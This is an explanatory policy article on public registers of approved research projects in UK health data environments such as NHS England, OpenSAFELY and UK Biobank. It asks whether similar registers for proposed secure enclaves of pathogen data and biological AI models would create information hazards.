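# Public registers of approved research projects and information hazards in biological AI enclaves

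## What are project registers, research enclaves and information hazards?

A public register of research projects lists the studies that a holder of sensitive data has approved, who runs them and why. Health data holders in the United Kingdom publish many such lists. HDR UK, the country's institute for health data research, calls them data use registers and says they show the public how their data are used, "by whom, and for what purpose". In 2025 and 2026 biosecurity researchers proposed keeping pathogen data, and the AI models trained on them, in the same kind of secure computing system that already protects health records. A register for that system might itself help somebody do harm, a problem that health registers mostly avoid.

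An ordinary register entry might describe a cardiologist's plan to use hospital and general practice records to find out whether patients who stop taking statins after a first heart attack are more likely to have a second. It would give the cardiologist's name and university hospital, the datasets, the date of approval and a sentence on the expected benefit to patients.

Now suppose a virologist fills in the same form for a project to train an AI model on measurements of how changes in a virus's surface protein let it escape the antibodies that people carry from earlier infections. The project may be entirely benign, since vaccine designers need to know which variants are likely to escape. But anyone who reads the completed form learns that such measurements exist, which virus they cover, which laboratory works with them, who can log in, and that a committee of experts thought the question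 worth pursuing. The form reveals no method or genetic sequence. People disagree about whether the information it does reveal would help an attacker, a question that hardly arises for the statin study.

### How a trusted research environment works

Both projects would run in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where approved researchers analyse sensitive data in place and only checked results may leave. The terms "data safe haven" and "secure data environment" mean much the same thing. Data holders used to send out copies of their files. HDR UK's *Trusted Research* (2020) describes a "decisive pivot" from that practice to one in which analysts work on the data through a secure remote connection.

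The cardiologist submits an application describing the research question, the team and the datasets, and the data holder decides whether to approve it. Reviewers of applications for National Health Service data ask whether the project makes good use of the data, is lawful and is in the public interest, according to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023). The cardiologist's institution also signs an agreement that limits use of the data to the approved purpose.

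Approval gives researchers access to only part of the collection. UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework* describes a typical set of limits in an environment that links long-running population studies to health records. Researchers there see data only from the studies that agreed to their specific project. The operators exclude names, dates of birth and free-text notes, and give no location in England more precise than the region.

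In a research enclave, users bring their code to the data instead of taking records away (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*). They work on isolated virtual machines with two-factor log-in, no inbound internet connection and tight control over what software they may install. Some enclaves also publish a job log, a record of each program that anyone runs against the real data.

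The output check comes last. In the environment described in the University of Dundee's *The Five Safes Framework for Trusted Research Environments (TREs)*, staff review every result, including the outputs of AI models, and release only summary data. A table showing two patients of a certain age with a rare condition in one small town would fail, because a neighbour might recognise them.

Most British environments organise these controls under the Five Safes, a framework from the Office for National Statistics. The website *The Five Safes* sets out the framework's five questions. Is this use of the data appropriate (safe projects)? Can the users be trusted with the data (safe people)? Could the data themselves disclose something (safe data)? Does the facility limit misuse and mistakes (safe settings)? Are the results free of disclosures (safe outputs)? A data holder has to weigh the answers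 together, so that strong controls in one area can make up for weaker ones in another.

A companion page, *Using the Five Safes*, describes the extreme case, in which a data holder posts a file openly. The holder then cannot limit who reads the file, where, or for what purpose, so all the protection has to go into the content. A public register is such a file, yet none of the five questions covers whether a project's description is safe to publish. The output check covers what researchers want to take out of the environment, and the register entry is published separately. This omission matters very little for the statin study but might matter a good deal for the virologist's project.

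### Whom disclosure serves and whom secrecy protects

Health data holders publish registers so that the people who supplied the records can find out how their data was used. Those people usually have no say over individual studies. HDR UK argues for registers mainly on the grounds of patient and public confidence, but adds that researchers and funders use them to see which datasets are available.

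A biological AI enclave is a trusted research environment that holds hazardous pathogen data or biological AI models, instead of or as well as patient records. Its secrecy would protect the people an attacker might infect, who could be anyone and mostly have no records in the enclave. Data about a pathogen doesn't in itself raise privacy concerns, though some of the samples behind it will have come from patients.

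The same person can be both a patient in the data and a possible victim of an attack, and has a different reason to care about a register in each position. As a patient, they want to know which company is using which records and for what purpose, and they want a chance to object. An entry that omits the company's name is nearly worthless to them. As a possible victim, they have little use for most of these details and would prefer that attackers not have them.

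Possible victims have reasons to want disclosure as well as secrecy. They also carry the risk if a careless or malicious researcher gets through the checks, or if a committee approves work it should have refused, and they cannot judge any of this when the operator publishes nothing. A rule of withholding everything therefore meets only some of their concerns.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) discusses AI models that developers hold back from general release for biosecurity reasons. It argues that outsiders cannot tell whether such a restriction improved anyone's defences or merely protected the developer's interests unless the developer publishes its criteria, audit procedures and results in some safe form. The paper proposes temporary secrecy followed by a public account of what changed. It argues for this on grounds of fairness and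 offers no evidence that it would work. The proposal also suits an enclave less well than a model launch, because an embargo on a model ends when the developer releases it, whereas there is no set date when knowledge of how a virus evades immunity stops being dangerous.

Applicants also have a stake. Bloomfield and colleagues point to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) committees that screen requests for human genetic data. These committees can take months to decide, scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary, and applicants have almost no way to appeal. A register of approved projects would do little for rejected applicants because it does not list refusals.

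### Information hazards

The vocabulary for this kind of harm comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes lies and errors, though they can also do damage. Bostrom classifies the hazards in several ways, including by the form the information takes. The forms that matter for a register are data, ideas and attention, and the example of a burglar can illustrate all three.

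A **data hazard** lies in specific details, such as the code that switches off a house alarm.

An **idea hazard** is a risk created by spreading a general idea, even without details. For example, a burglar who had never thought of uncollected post as a sign of an empty house can work out the rest once someone mentions it. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it.

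An **attention hazard** arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. Suppose a neighbourhood watch puts up a notice urging the residents of one street to mend their back gates. Anyone could already have walked down the lane and seen the broken latches, but a burglar who reads the notice only has to search that street instead of the whole town.

Bostrom argues that drawing attention to an idea can be hazardous because an adversary must otherwise search through countless ways to do harm, most of them unpromising. An adversary who learns which few are worth trying saves a great deal of effort. Defenders who concentrate their discussions on the worst weaknesses therefore produce the list that an adversary would want.

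A typical register entry contains no sequences or laboratory protocols, so it will seldom be a data hazard, although published analysis code could come closer to being one. A project title might convey a hazardous idea. The larger worry is that a biological AI enclave's register could draw attention to dangerous topics, because its approved projects would show which questions experts considered worth studying but dangerous enough to restrict.

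Bostrom's paper does not settle how much weight this deserves. It catalogues the ways in which information can harm, but expressly sets aside how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. Bostrom also warned that "clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire", because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. A register that visibly withholds a project's title could likewise draw attention to that project.

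The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, adopts Bostrom's definition but notes that almost any information could conceivably help someone do harm. It therefore focuses on a narrower category, the "information hazard of concern", meaning information that a person could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. On a plain reading, few project titles would qualify, because knowing that a laboratory studies immune escape, for example, gives a person very little to misapply. The case for keeping titles out of a register therefore has to rest on attention hazards, which the narrower definition largely does not cover.

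The argument is plausible, because a similar one already exists for AI models. In *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026) support more testing of biological AI tools, but they worry that detailed results would show malicious users which tools work best for harmful purposes. They call such results a "blueprint", which seems too strong a word for a ranking. They propose publishing general performance figures and showing the sensitive ones only to vetted people.

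### What an enclave would hold, and whether any exists

The most dangerous data in an enclave would be functional data, meaning laboratory measurements that connect a change in a virus to a change in what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues include transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical countermeasures in this category. They sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels and would require an enclave only for the top two, leaving the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. The virologist's project would fall in those top two levels.

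An enclave would also hold the models that researchers train on such data. Under the proposal, the operator would stop users from exporting the raw weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on high-hazard content, and would guard against attempts to extract the training data from the model. Besides checking outputs for identifiable people, staff would screen them for dangerous sequences, usable protocols and advice on how to optimise a pathogen.

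The case for restricting access to data, which is easier to control than much else about AI, rests on a few experiments. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and its performance on virus-related tests fell noticeably. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, and the model did poorly on human viruses as a result. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which SARS-CoV-2 variants escape immunity.

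These results are good evidence that training data shape what a model can do, but they are weaker support for this particular enclave. The additional training used plain sequences, which the scheme places near the bottom of its scale, while the enclave would hold functional measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues call the importance of functional data an assumption. They note that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say that the scheme would need revision if models can generalise well enough from sequences. Their rules would apply only to newly created data, so data that are already public would stay public.

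As of late 2026 such an enclave is still a proposal. Bloomfield and colleagues cite working examples only from health research, and they concede that none has been proven for large-scale AI training. In February 2026 *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, urged governments and funders to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data. Judd (2026), in an April memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, called on the US government to build managed-access infrastructure, which would admit only vetted users. In May, Aveggio and colleagues recommended that funders pay for secure enclaves, among other things. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), still described the data levels as a proposal. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* notes that US national laboratories could host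 AI training on classified or sensitive pathogen data, and a classified enclave might not appear in any of these documents.

Managed access to AI models, by contrast, has already begun. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced that the company would sponsor access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research, for developers it trusts to build defensive tools. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it as credits and trusted access to models. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), contains no plan for an enclave of pathogen data and does not mention a project register.

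The enclave proposals contain little about registers either. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the Bloomfield paper, objected to posting hazardous data where nobody can track who downloads them. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want identity checks, tamper-proof audit logs and software that flags unusual behaviour. These would let the operator see who is using the data, but the listed requirements don't oblige the operator to tell anyone else.

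## What do health data environments publish about approved projects?

England's practice of publishing a register grew out of a row in early 2014 over who had received patients' hospital records. NHS England was preparing care.data, a programme to copy information from general practice records into a national database. The Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), a public body that already held hospital data, was to run it. That February the *Daily Telegraph* reported that HSCIC's predecessor, the NHS Information Centre, had sold 13 years of hospital data covering 47 million patients to the Staple Inn Actuarial Society, a body for insurance professionals. The Week's *NHS hospital records of nearly 50m patients sold to insurers* repeated the newspaper's description of files that tracked patients by date of birth and postcode.

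HSCIC disputed part of this, telling National Health Executive that the files did not contain full postcodes or dates of birth, and that the actuaries had studied general variation in critical illness, not individual premiums. But it accepted that its predecessor should have scrutinised the request more closely.

### How the 2014 dispute produced a register

MPs on the Health Committee questioned campaigners the day after the story broke. In the transcript, UK Parliament's *Oral evidence*, Phil Booth of the privacy group medConfidential asks for "a complete, comprehensive historical record of what actually has gone out". He complains that outsiders saw only the decisions of one small advisory group, while officials made other decisions outside that group and without minutes.

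He also wanted HSCIC to stop handing out copies of the data. He argued that it should keep the data in one place and have independent experts check each incoming query and outgoing answer. That is very close to a trusted research environment, so the campaigners were asking for both the enclave and the register, and did not see one as a substitute for the other.

HSCIC published its first register in early April 2014. According to Digital Health's *HSCIC publishes data audit* (2014), it covered April to December 2013, when HSCIC approved 459 releases to 160 organisations, 56 of them commercial. Each entry gave the organisation, the type of data, the legal basis and the purpose. Booth immediately said that the register was incomplete. It left out companies with long-running commercial licences, including PA Consulting, which had loaded hospital data onto Google's servers, and it left out information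 passed to the police.

In January 2014, a few weeks before the scandal, HSCIC's board asked its staff for a quarterly report to help it oversee data releases. The report was to list every organisation that had requested data or held a contract for it, with the reason and the legal basis. After the scandal, the board also asked Sir Nick Partridge, a non-executive director, to find out what data HSCIC's predecessor had released between 2005 and 2013.

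*Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (Partridge, 2014) covers 3,059 releases of data that could identify someone. Universities received 879 of them and private companies received 588 (about a fifth of the total). Auditors from the accountancy firm PwC could not establish who had received the data in two releases. A contractor, Northgate, handled releases of hospital data until 2009, and PwC found no confirmation that the approval committee had authorised any of the Northgate releases it sampled. Nine studies were receiving death records without a clearance they needed from the Office for National Statistics, and HSCIC suspended them. Four agreements still allowed three re-insurance companies to use data until 2015 or 2016, so HSCIC wrote to ask the companies to delete it early.

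PwC found no deliberate wrongdoing by staff, and no patient had complained of a breach. But Partridge wrote that the records of decisions were so poor that it was unclear whether every release had served an appropriate purpose. A register also depends on good records, since a data holder can only publish what it wrote down.

Several of Partridge's nine recommendations shaped what came next. HSCIC was to publish its decisions and the details and purpose of every release on its website. The register was to include data still in use under agreements made by HSCIC's predecessor, which met one of Booth's objections. HSCIC was also to look for a technical way to let researchers use data without sending it to them.

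The early registers were slow to appear. HSCIC's *Progress on Partridge review* (2014) records that the second came out on 2 July and covered January to March, so some of the releases were already six months old when it was published. A ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* confirms that the register was published quarterly. HSCIC later became NHS Digital, which relaunched the list in July 2021 as the Data Uses Register. In NHS Digital's announcement, its interim chief executive, Simon Bolton, promised that people would see exactly who had received their data and why. NHS Digital merged into NHS England in February 2023, and NHS England now updates the register monthly.

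### The 2022 standard

In 2021, the UK Health Data Research Alliance, a group of organisations that hold health data, reviewed data holders' practices and found that almost half had no public register. The rest differed in what they published and how promptly. The Alliance responded with a common standard, *Improving transparency in the use of health data for research*, published on 25 January 2022.

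The standard makes five recommendations:

1. Every organisation that controls or looks after health data for research should publish a register and actively promote it.
2. Entries should appear in near real time, fed directly from the application form. While a holder is moving to that system, its register should run no more than three months behind its approvals.
3. The register should exist in a form people can read and a form computers can process.
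4. Entries should follow a common format built on the Five Safes.
5. Entries should link to findings and other outputs as these appear.

For the fourth recommendation, the Alliance set a minimum of seven fields: the lead applicant's organisation, the project title, a lay summary, a statement of public benefit, the latest approval date, the names of the datasets, and whether researchers work inside a trusted research environment or receive a copy of the data. It chose fields that applicants would already have filled in, so that data holders could not cite extra work as a reason for delay.

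The full specification is much longer and adds the names of everyone authorised to use the data, the funders, a technical summary for specialists, the legal basis, any permission to pass the data on, and links to outputs "including code used".

The minimum entry therefore names no researchers. For the virologist training a model on immune escape, it would omit her name but include her project's title, summary and datasets, which are the parts most likely to draw attention to a dangerous topic. These priorities suit patients, but an enclave could not make its register safe just by publishing only the health sector's minimum.

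In the letter of intent that new members sign, the Alliance also expects them to list new requests for data as well as active projects. Few registers include such requests. Readers could compare the two lists to work out which requests had failed or stalled, even without a list of refusals. But the letter binds only members, and the seven minimum fields describe approved work.

In the consultation on the standard, 60 people completed an online survey, and 93% of them backed all five recommendations to some degree. Focus groups with patient and public panels added 54 responses. People who volunteer for a consultation on data registers probably care about them more than most people do. The survey measured whether respondents liked the proposals, and the next section covers what registers achieve.

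HDR UK offers a shared register on its Gateway website for data holders that lack the staff or software to run their own. HDR UK's *Exploring Data Uses / Research Projects* explains that anyone can search the register and that entries can change as a project goes on. It also suggests that researchers use the register to find collaborators. Each dataset's description now links to the projects that have used it, so a reader can find out who is studying a particular dataset.

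### What data holders publish now

NHS England's *Data Uses Registers* is organised around legal agreements. For each agreement, it gives details including the organisations that control the data, the purpose, the datasets, the legal basis, whether the use is commercial, whether the recipient may share the data further, and when any physical files were sent. The register is available as interactive reports and as a spreadsheet.

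The register omits some uses of data, so anyone who wants to know everything that happens to their hospital records has to consult several documents. Since the 2023 merger, NHS England has listed its internal uses in a separate Internal Data Flow Record. Tracing requests, disease registration data and some COVID-19 releases also have their own lists.

The spreadsheet lets other people rearrange the data. medConfidential's *NHS Digital Data Release Register* sorts the entries by whether each release honoured patients' opt-outs, and its headline figure for August 2026 is that NHS England did so in 27% of 2,128 releases. However, only 125 entries, about 6%, are marked with a plain "yes". The 27% seems to count every release except the 1,551 marked as containing no confidential data, and so to include 219 that went ahead under a statutory exemption from consent.

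Scotland's Public Benefit and Privacy Panel for Health and Social Care names the applicant in every entry. Its list of applications approved up to 31 July 2026 shows that William Whiteley of the University of Edinburgh was approved to study how the shingles vaccine affects stroke and dementia (HSC-PBPP, 2026). The decision took 40 days, 22 of which counted as the panel's own time. The entry links to the lay summary.

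The table compares these two registers with the Alliance standard and OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English general practice records. "Not listed" means that the holder does not mention the item when describing its register, or that the main list has no column for it.

| Detail | UK Health Data Research Alliance standard | NHS England | HSC-PBPP (Scotland) | OpenSAFELY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
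| Researcher's name | Full version only | Not listed | Yes | Study lead in the fullest entries; every user in the job log |
| Institution | Minimum field | Yes | Yes | In the fullest entries and the job log |
| Lay summary | Minimum field | Statement of purpose | Yes, by link | Yes |
| Datasets | Minimum field | Yes | Not listed | Visible in the code once public |
| Dates | Latest approval | Start and end of agreement; release of files | Days taken to decide | Approval date in the fullest entries; start of every run |
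| Refusals | Not a field | No | No | No |
| Outputs | Link, full version only | Not listed | Not listed | Link in the fullest entries |
| Analysis code | Link, full version only | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, after a permitted delay |

None of the three registers lists refusals, so readers cannot tell how often reviewers refused applications, or whose. Meeting minutes can fill part of this gap. NHS England's *AGD minutes 26th March 2026* (2026), from the group that advises it on data applications, identify cases by reference number while the group is still discussing them. They also record members' conflicts of interest, which no register in the table does.

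UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health information on half a million people, emphasizes results more. It keeps a searchable list of the papers that its approved projects have produced. It also lists active projects approved since 2012, which anyone can search by disease or year. Each project, such as *Causal relationship between reduced kidney function and cancer risk*, has a public abstract. Universities also publish their own lists. The University of Manchester's *Current UK Biobank projects involving UoM researchers* gives the lead researcher and end date for each study and links to the abstract.

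UK Biobank is more cautious about code. Its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* supports sharing, which some journals require, but warns that researchers may have run their scripts on participants' data. A script written while working with real data can contain pieces of that data, for example in a comment or a pasted result. Since 30 April 2026, researchers have had to check new files with UK Biobank's audit tool before posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They must also tell UK Biobank about every public code account they hold.

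### How OpenSAFELY publishes its code and logs every run

OpenSAFELY avoids most of that problem by keeping researchers away from the data while they write. The Bennett Institute at Oxford built the platform during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it now covers the general practice records of more than 99% of people in England. It served only pandemic research until February 2026, when the Bennett Institute opened it to other subjects (*OpenSAFELY news you can apply to do non covid research from today*, 2026).

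After NHS England approves an application, OpenSAFELY's *Approved Projects* page lists the project's title and a summary in the researchers' own words. Some entries contain nothing else, while the fullest, such as one on inequalities in three respiratory viruses, also give the study lead, the institution, the approval date and a link to the project's progress, code and outputs. Patients can also read on the page that the first 155 projects, approved under emergency powers, could have used their records even if they had asked their doctor not to share them.

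After approval, according to *OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024), the researcher uses a purpose-built query language to define the patients and variables needed. The platform then generates dummy data with the same structure as the real records but no connection to any patient. The researcher develops the whole analysis on this dummy data, usually on their own computer. Because the code is written without access to real records, nobody has to search it for patient details before publishing it.

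To run the analysis on the real data, the researcher must first put the code on GitHub. They divide it into steps called actions and list these in a file that sets their order. They then submit a request through the OpenSAFELY Jobs website, and the platform runs the code inside the secure data centre. The researcher sees only summary tables, graphs and technical logs. At least two trained people check any results before the researcher can take them out, according to the Bennett Institute (2025).

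Every request also appears in OpenSAFELY's public *Event log*, which shows the institution, the project, the user's name, the start time, how many of the requested jobs finished and whether the run succeeded. For example, it shows that on 9 September 2025 a University of Bristol team studying illness after COVID-19 started a run that failed with 1 of its 904 jobs complete. Three days later the team had another run in progress, with 836 of 896 jobs complete.

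The log can disclose more than the register entry. One project by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine has the broad title "Effectiveness and safety of COVID-19 treatments for hospitalised patients". The log also shows that the workspace where its team runs the code is named after two drugs, tocilizumab and sarilumab. This is harmless in a study of licensed medicines. In a pathogen enclave, a workspace name might reveal the virus even if a committee had carefully approved a vague title.

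#### How long the code can stay private

OpenSAFELY uses both public and private GitHub projects, and only members of its GitHub group can see the private ones, according to its *GitHub Organisation User Access Policy*. Accounts of the platform, however, often give the impression that everyone can read the code as soon as it runs. For example, the Bennett Institute writes that researchers must make code "available online using GitHub" before they submit it, and Nab and colleagues describe a public log of every line ever run on real data.

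Researchers may keep their code private while the analysis is in progress, but they must make it public when they publish results or within 12 months of first running it on patient data, whichever comes first. OpenSAFELY's *Policies for Researchers* state the same limit. For up to a year, an outsider may therefore be able to see who ran code, for which project and at what minute, but not the code itself.

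The deadline seems to depend partly on reminders. OpenSAFELY's *Publishing your GitHub Repository* tells researchers to ask the technical staff to make a private project public, and says they will receive a prompt if their first run was more than 12 months ago. Nab and colleagues found that all 59 completed OpenSAFELY papers indexed on PubMed by January 2024 had shared their code, compared with fewer than 0.5% of papers in medical and health research generally. The count excludes teams that never published a paper, so it cannot show whether they opened their code on time.

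Making a project public also exposes its earlier versions. The same guide advises researchers to delete old drafts and unused files first, but notes that the deleted material stays in the project's history. For a health study, this may reveal some messy early work. If an enclave released a pathogen model's code at all, it would first have to review every earlier version.

OpenSAFELY requires separate approval to publish results. Under its *Publication of results policy*, updated in March 2026, two members of the Bennett Institute review each paper or presentation. Researchers may decline the reviewers' suggestions, but they need final approval from the Department of Health and Social Care before publishing.

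OpenSAFELY's researcher policies bar neural networks, large language models and other generative AI unless the user has exceptional permission. Its stated reasons include the work of checking such large outputs and the lack of a recognised way to judge what some kinds of model might disclose. The platform's code and logs are so open partly because it confines itself to statistics whose results people can inspect in a table, whereas a biological AI enclave would exist mainly to train models on dangerous data.

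### Legal duties and permitted secrecy

British registers are based on a mix of law, contract conditions and expectation. The UK Health Data Research Alliance states that national bodies are legally obliged to publish this information, and that ethics committees require research databases to publish a minimum set of details as a condition of approval. It also links registers to the first principle of the Data Protection Act, which requires organisations to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. The standard mentions the Digital Economy Act 2017 only in a field that records whether a researcher is accredited under it.

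The law also requires NHS England to "have regard to" government guidance titled *NHS England's protection of patient data*, which covers the functions NHS England took over from NHS Digital, including the publication and dissemination of data. NHS England must consider the guidance but can depart from it for good reason.

Most of this legal pressure exists because the records are about people, so it would not apply to an enclave that held only laboratory measurements of viruses. For such an enclave to have a public register, a funder or legislator will probably have to require one specifically.

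The exceptions might transfer more easily. The Alliance accepts that a holder may delay an entry or keep it private to protect "the privacy of the research team and/or nature of the project", and gives non-disclosure agreements as an example. But it says secrecy should be "the exception, not the rule", and that the holder should still publish the number and types of organisations in this category. It also says lay representatives should review decisions to delay where possible.

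Registers already use totals in another sensitive area. The police and immigration authorities sometimes ask the NHS to trace a person, and naming the cases would defeat the purpose, so Partridge recommended that the register give the number of requests instead. He counted 28,744 requests and 10,647 successful traces for 2008 to 2013, and reported that immigration enforcement accounted for 59% of the successful traces for which records survived. These figures show how heavily the authorities use the service and which of them uses it most, without identifying anybody.

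The Alliance's exception does not explicitly cover danger to third parties. Its wording about the "nature of the project" could be read to include such danger, although the standard deals with confidential agreements and competition between researchers. The Alliance also assumes that few entries will be secret. In an enclave reserved for the most hazardous data, the exception could apply to every project, and the register would then contain only the number of projects and a list of types of organisation.

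## Do public registers earn trust or expose misuse?

An enclave that published only a count of its projects would lose whatever benefits a fuller register brings. Supporters tend to claim that patients want registers, that registers raise trust, and that they let outsiders catch misuse. There is reasonable evidence that people want the information a register contains, but almost none that publishing it changes how much they trust anyone. Outsiders have used registers to challenge a data holder's choice of users, but when somebody broke the rules, the evidence came from other sources.

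### What people say they want

The consultation on the UK Health Data Research Alliance's standard included a direct question about registers, but the 93% support came only from the 60 people who completed the online survey. The Alliance stresses that 75 members of the public gave feedback, but that total includes the focus groups. If all 54 focus-group responses came from members of the public, only 21 survey respondents were members of the public, and the 93% mostly reflects the opinions of researchers, data holders and other professionals.

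Volunteers in such a consultation can identify what a register's most interested readers would need. For example, they pointed out that an online register does not reach people without internet access, and that data holders must promote a register if they want the public to find it. But their answers do not show what share of patients wants a register or would open one.

Citizens' juries avoid some of this bias because the organisers recruit a cross-section of the public and the jurors hear evidence before they vote. Between March and May 2021, three juries considered data schemes that the NHS had introduced or expanded during the pandemic. Government Transformation's *Citizen Juries support health data sharing in Covid pandemic* reports a total of 53 jurors. Each jury spent 36 hours over eight days hearing witnesses and deliberating, according to the University of Manchester's *More transparency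 key to public support for health data sharing*. At least 87% of jurors broadly supported each scheme, but 77% were "very much in support" of OpenSAFELY, compared with 38% for NHS England's COVID-19 Data Store.

Computing's *Experts, not MPs, should assess NHS data sharing* attributes the Data Store's lower score to worries about a lack of transparency. Laverty, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *The power and promise of transparency*, observed the juries' small-group discussions and found that jurors often appealed to transparency and trust. OpenSAFELY publishes its projects and its job log, so the gap between the two schemes suggests that registers may earn trust. But OpenSAFELY also prevents researchers from downloading patient records, which jurors may have valued just as much. Jurors voted on whole schemes, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of a published list.

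Larger surveys have asked about access to data, not registers. Digital Health's *Citizens’ juries back opt-out for health data* describes an older Wellcome Trust report based on a survey of 2,000 people and some workshops. The report concluded that about 20% of the public would never want researchers or companies to have their data. The rest would agree only if there was a clear public benefit, a condition that ruled out insurers. Metcalf and Sadowski, in *Asserting the public interest in health data*, cite five British studies published between 2013 and 2020 as evidence of widespread discomfort with private companies' access to health records. People with these views have good reason to want to know who is using the data and why, but the surveys don't show that they would check a register to find out.

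### Whether registers change trust

The July 2021 draft of the Alliance's standard stated that publishing the information in an accessible form "will help build public trust". In the final version, the Alliance changed this to say only that it helps organisations "demonstrate trustworthiness". The change matters because a register that reveals a badly chosen user ought to lower people's trust. The final standard still describes regular updates as crucial to public confidence, but it cites no study that measured people's trust before and after they saw a register.

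The Alliance also does not report how many people read a register. HDR UK's *The Data Use Register* advertises more than 800 entries on the shared Gateway register, but that number doesn't measure readership. The Alliance made its case without a before-and-after study or a count of readers, though either may exist.

Later work has the same gap. In 2023, HDR UK's Public Advisory Board and a group of data governance specialists introduced separate Transparency Standards for how data holders explain their access procedures. *New Transparency Standards Aim to Boost Public Trust*, from the *International Journal of Population Data Science*, reports that nineteen organisations have adopted the standards and produced web pages, videos and case studies. It predicts that these efforts will increase public confidence but gives no measurement of it.

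The closest thing to a measured effect is a count of people leaving UK Biobank after bad publicity. UK Biobank (2026), in a report by its oversight committee, gives the number of confirmed withdrawals after three sets of news stories:

| News story | Confirmed withdrawals |
|---|---|
| Insurance companies' use of the data | 31 |
| Use of the data by researchers in China | 166 |
| Participants' data offered for sale online in April 2026 | 158 by 22 May 2026, with 109 further requests undecided |

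News about Chinese researchers whom UK Biobank had approved prompted roughly as many participants to leave as news that somebody was trying to sell the data, although the number who left over the attempted sale may have risen since. UK Biobank can contact about 425,000 participants, so fewer than one in 2,000 left each time. This suggests that disclosing approved users can lead some participants to leave even when nobody has broken a rule.

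Withdrawals are a crude measure of trust. Someone can lose confidence in UK Biobank but stay in the study because leaving takes effort or because they still care about the research. In 2026, staff also sent more information to some people who asked to leave, and nine of them changed their minds.

The committee concluded that the timing of communication was the main cause of participants' dissatisfaction. Those who heard about the sale from the media before UK Biobank told them experienced what the committee calls a "trust shock", and the tone of their messages improved after UK Biobank contacted them directly. The committee gives no figures for the change in tone. If it is right, a register has a weakness, because it informs only people who look at it, and participants who don't will still learn about a controversial project from a newspaper.

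### When outsiders objected to approved users

UK Biobank is the best test of whether registers expose misuse, because it has published a long list of projects and been through several controversies. In October 2023 the campaign group medConfidential examined the list in *What is biobank doing?* (2023). It copied about 3,500 projects into a spreadsheet and looked into four, chosen more or less at random.

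One applicant, an AI company, claimed on its website to have 13 offices in eight countries and misspelled two of the cities. Other records showed that it had two employees and a registered office at a house in California. The second company had gone bankrupt, the third seemed to have moved into a different business, and the fourth looked fine.

The register listed little more than the applicants' names and project summaries, and medConfidential's campaigners found the rest on websites and in business records. They could not tell whether the company in California had received a copy of the data, or even biological samples, because UK Biobank did not publish that information. They raised pointed questions but had no proof of misuse. Four projects are far too few to show how common such applicants were.

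#### Insurance companies in 2023

The following month, the *Observer* reported that UK Biobank had provided data to insurance companies several times between 2020 and 2023. According to Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers’ knowledge* (2023), the newspaper contrasted this with a promise, on UK Biobank's website until February 2006, that insurers would not get even anonymised data.

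UK Biobank's chief executive, Sir Rory Collins, called the story extremely misleading. He said all participants had agreed to let approved researchers from commercial organisations use their de-identified data for health research in the public interest. UK Biobank also said it had revised the wording about insurers by the time it recruited participants. According to BioNews' *UK Biobank responds to claim it shared data with insurance companies*, Collins also said that an expert committee, with independent ethical advice, decided on such applications.

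Neither account explains how the *Observer* found the projects. A reporter could have started with UK Biobank's public list, which named applicants and summarised their plans. But the list could not have shown that UK Biobank had once promised something different, so the newspaper needed an old web page for that.

The two sides disagreed about whether an approved use was acceptable, and nobody showed that an insurer had broken its agreement. Metcalf and Sadowski note that Collins identified no significant factual error in the story. They argue that insurers' research is not in the public interest because insurers can use the results to sort people by risk, including people who never joined UK Biobank. Removing names from the data does not prevent insurers from harming people in this way.

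UK Biobank appears to have changed its policy since then. On its page for participants, it says it "used to" treat the few applicants from insurance companies like other researchers, which implies that it no longer does. medConfidential also says that UK Biobank changed its mind. Of all the controversies, this one comes closest to a case of public scrutiny changing who gets the data, though neither organization says what prompted the change.

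#### Researchers in China

The register contributed more clearly to the argument about China. medConfidential's *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026) reports that in May 2024 campaigners counted at least 7 Chinese institutions among the 20 projects UK Biobank had listed most recently. In 2025, intelligence officials expressed concern after one in five successful applications came from China, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*.

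medConfidential also says that UK Biobank sent data to an organisation after it had come under sanctions, and that anyone could learn this from the *Guardian* or from UK Biobank's own website. A reader needs only an institution's name and an approval date to make that kind of check against a public sanctions list.

UK Biobank responded to media coverage of its access model by saying it would act if government policy changed. It also quoted a government statement that only legitimate researchers receive health data, with identifying details removed.

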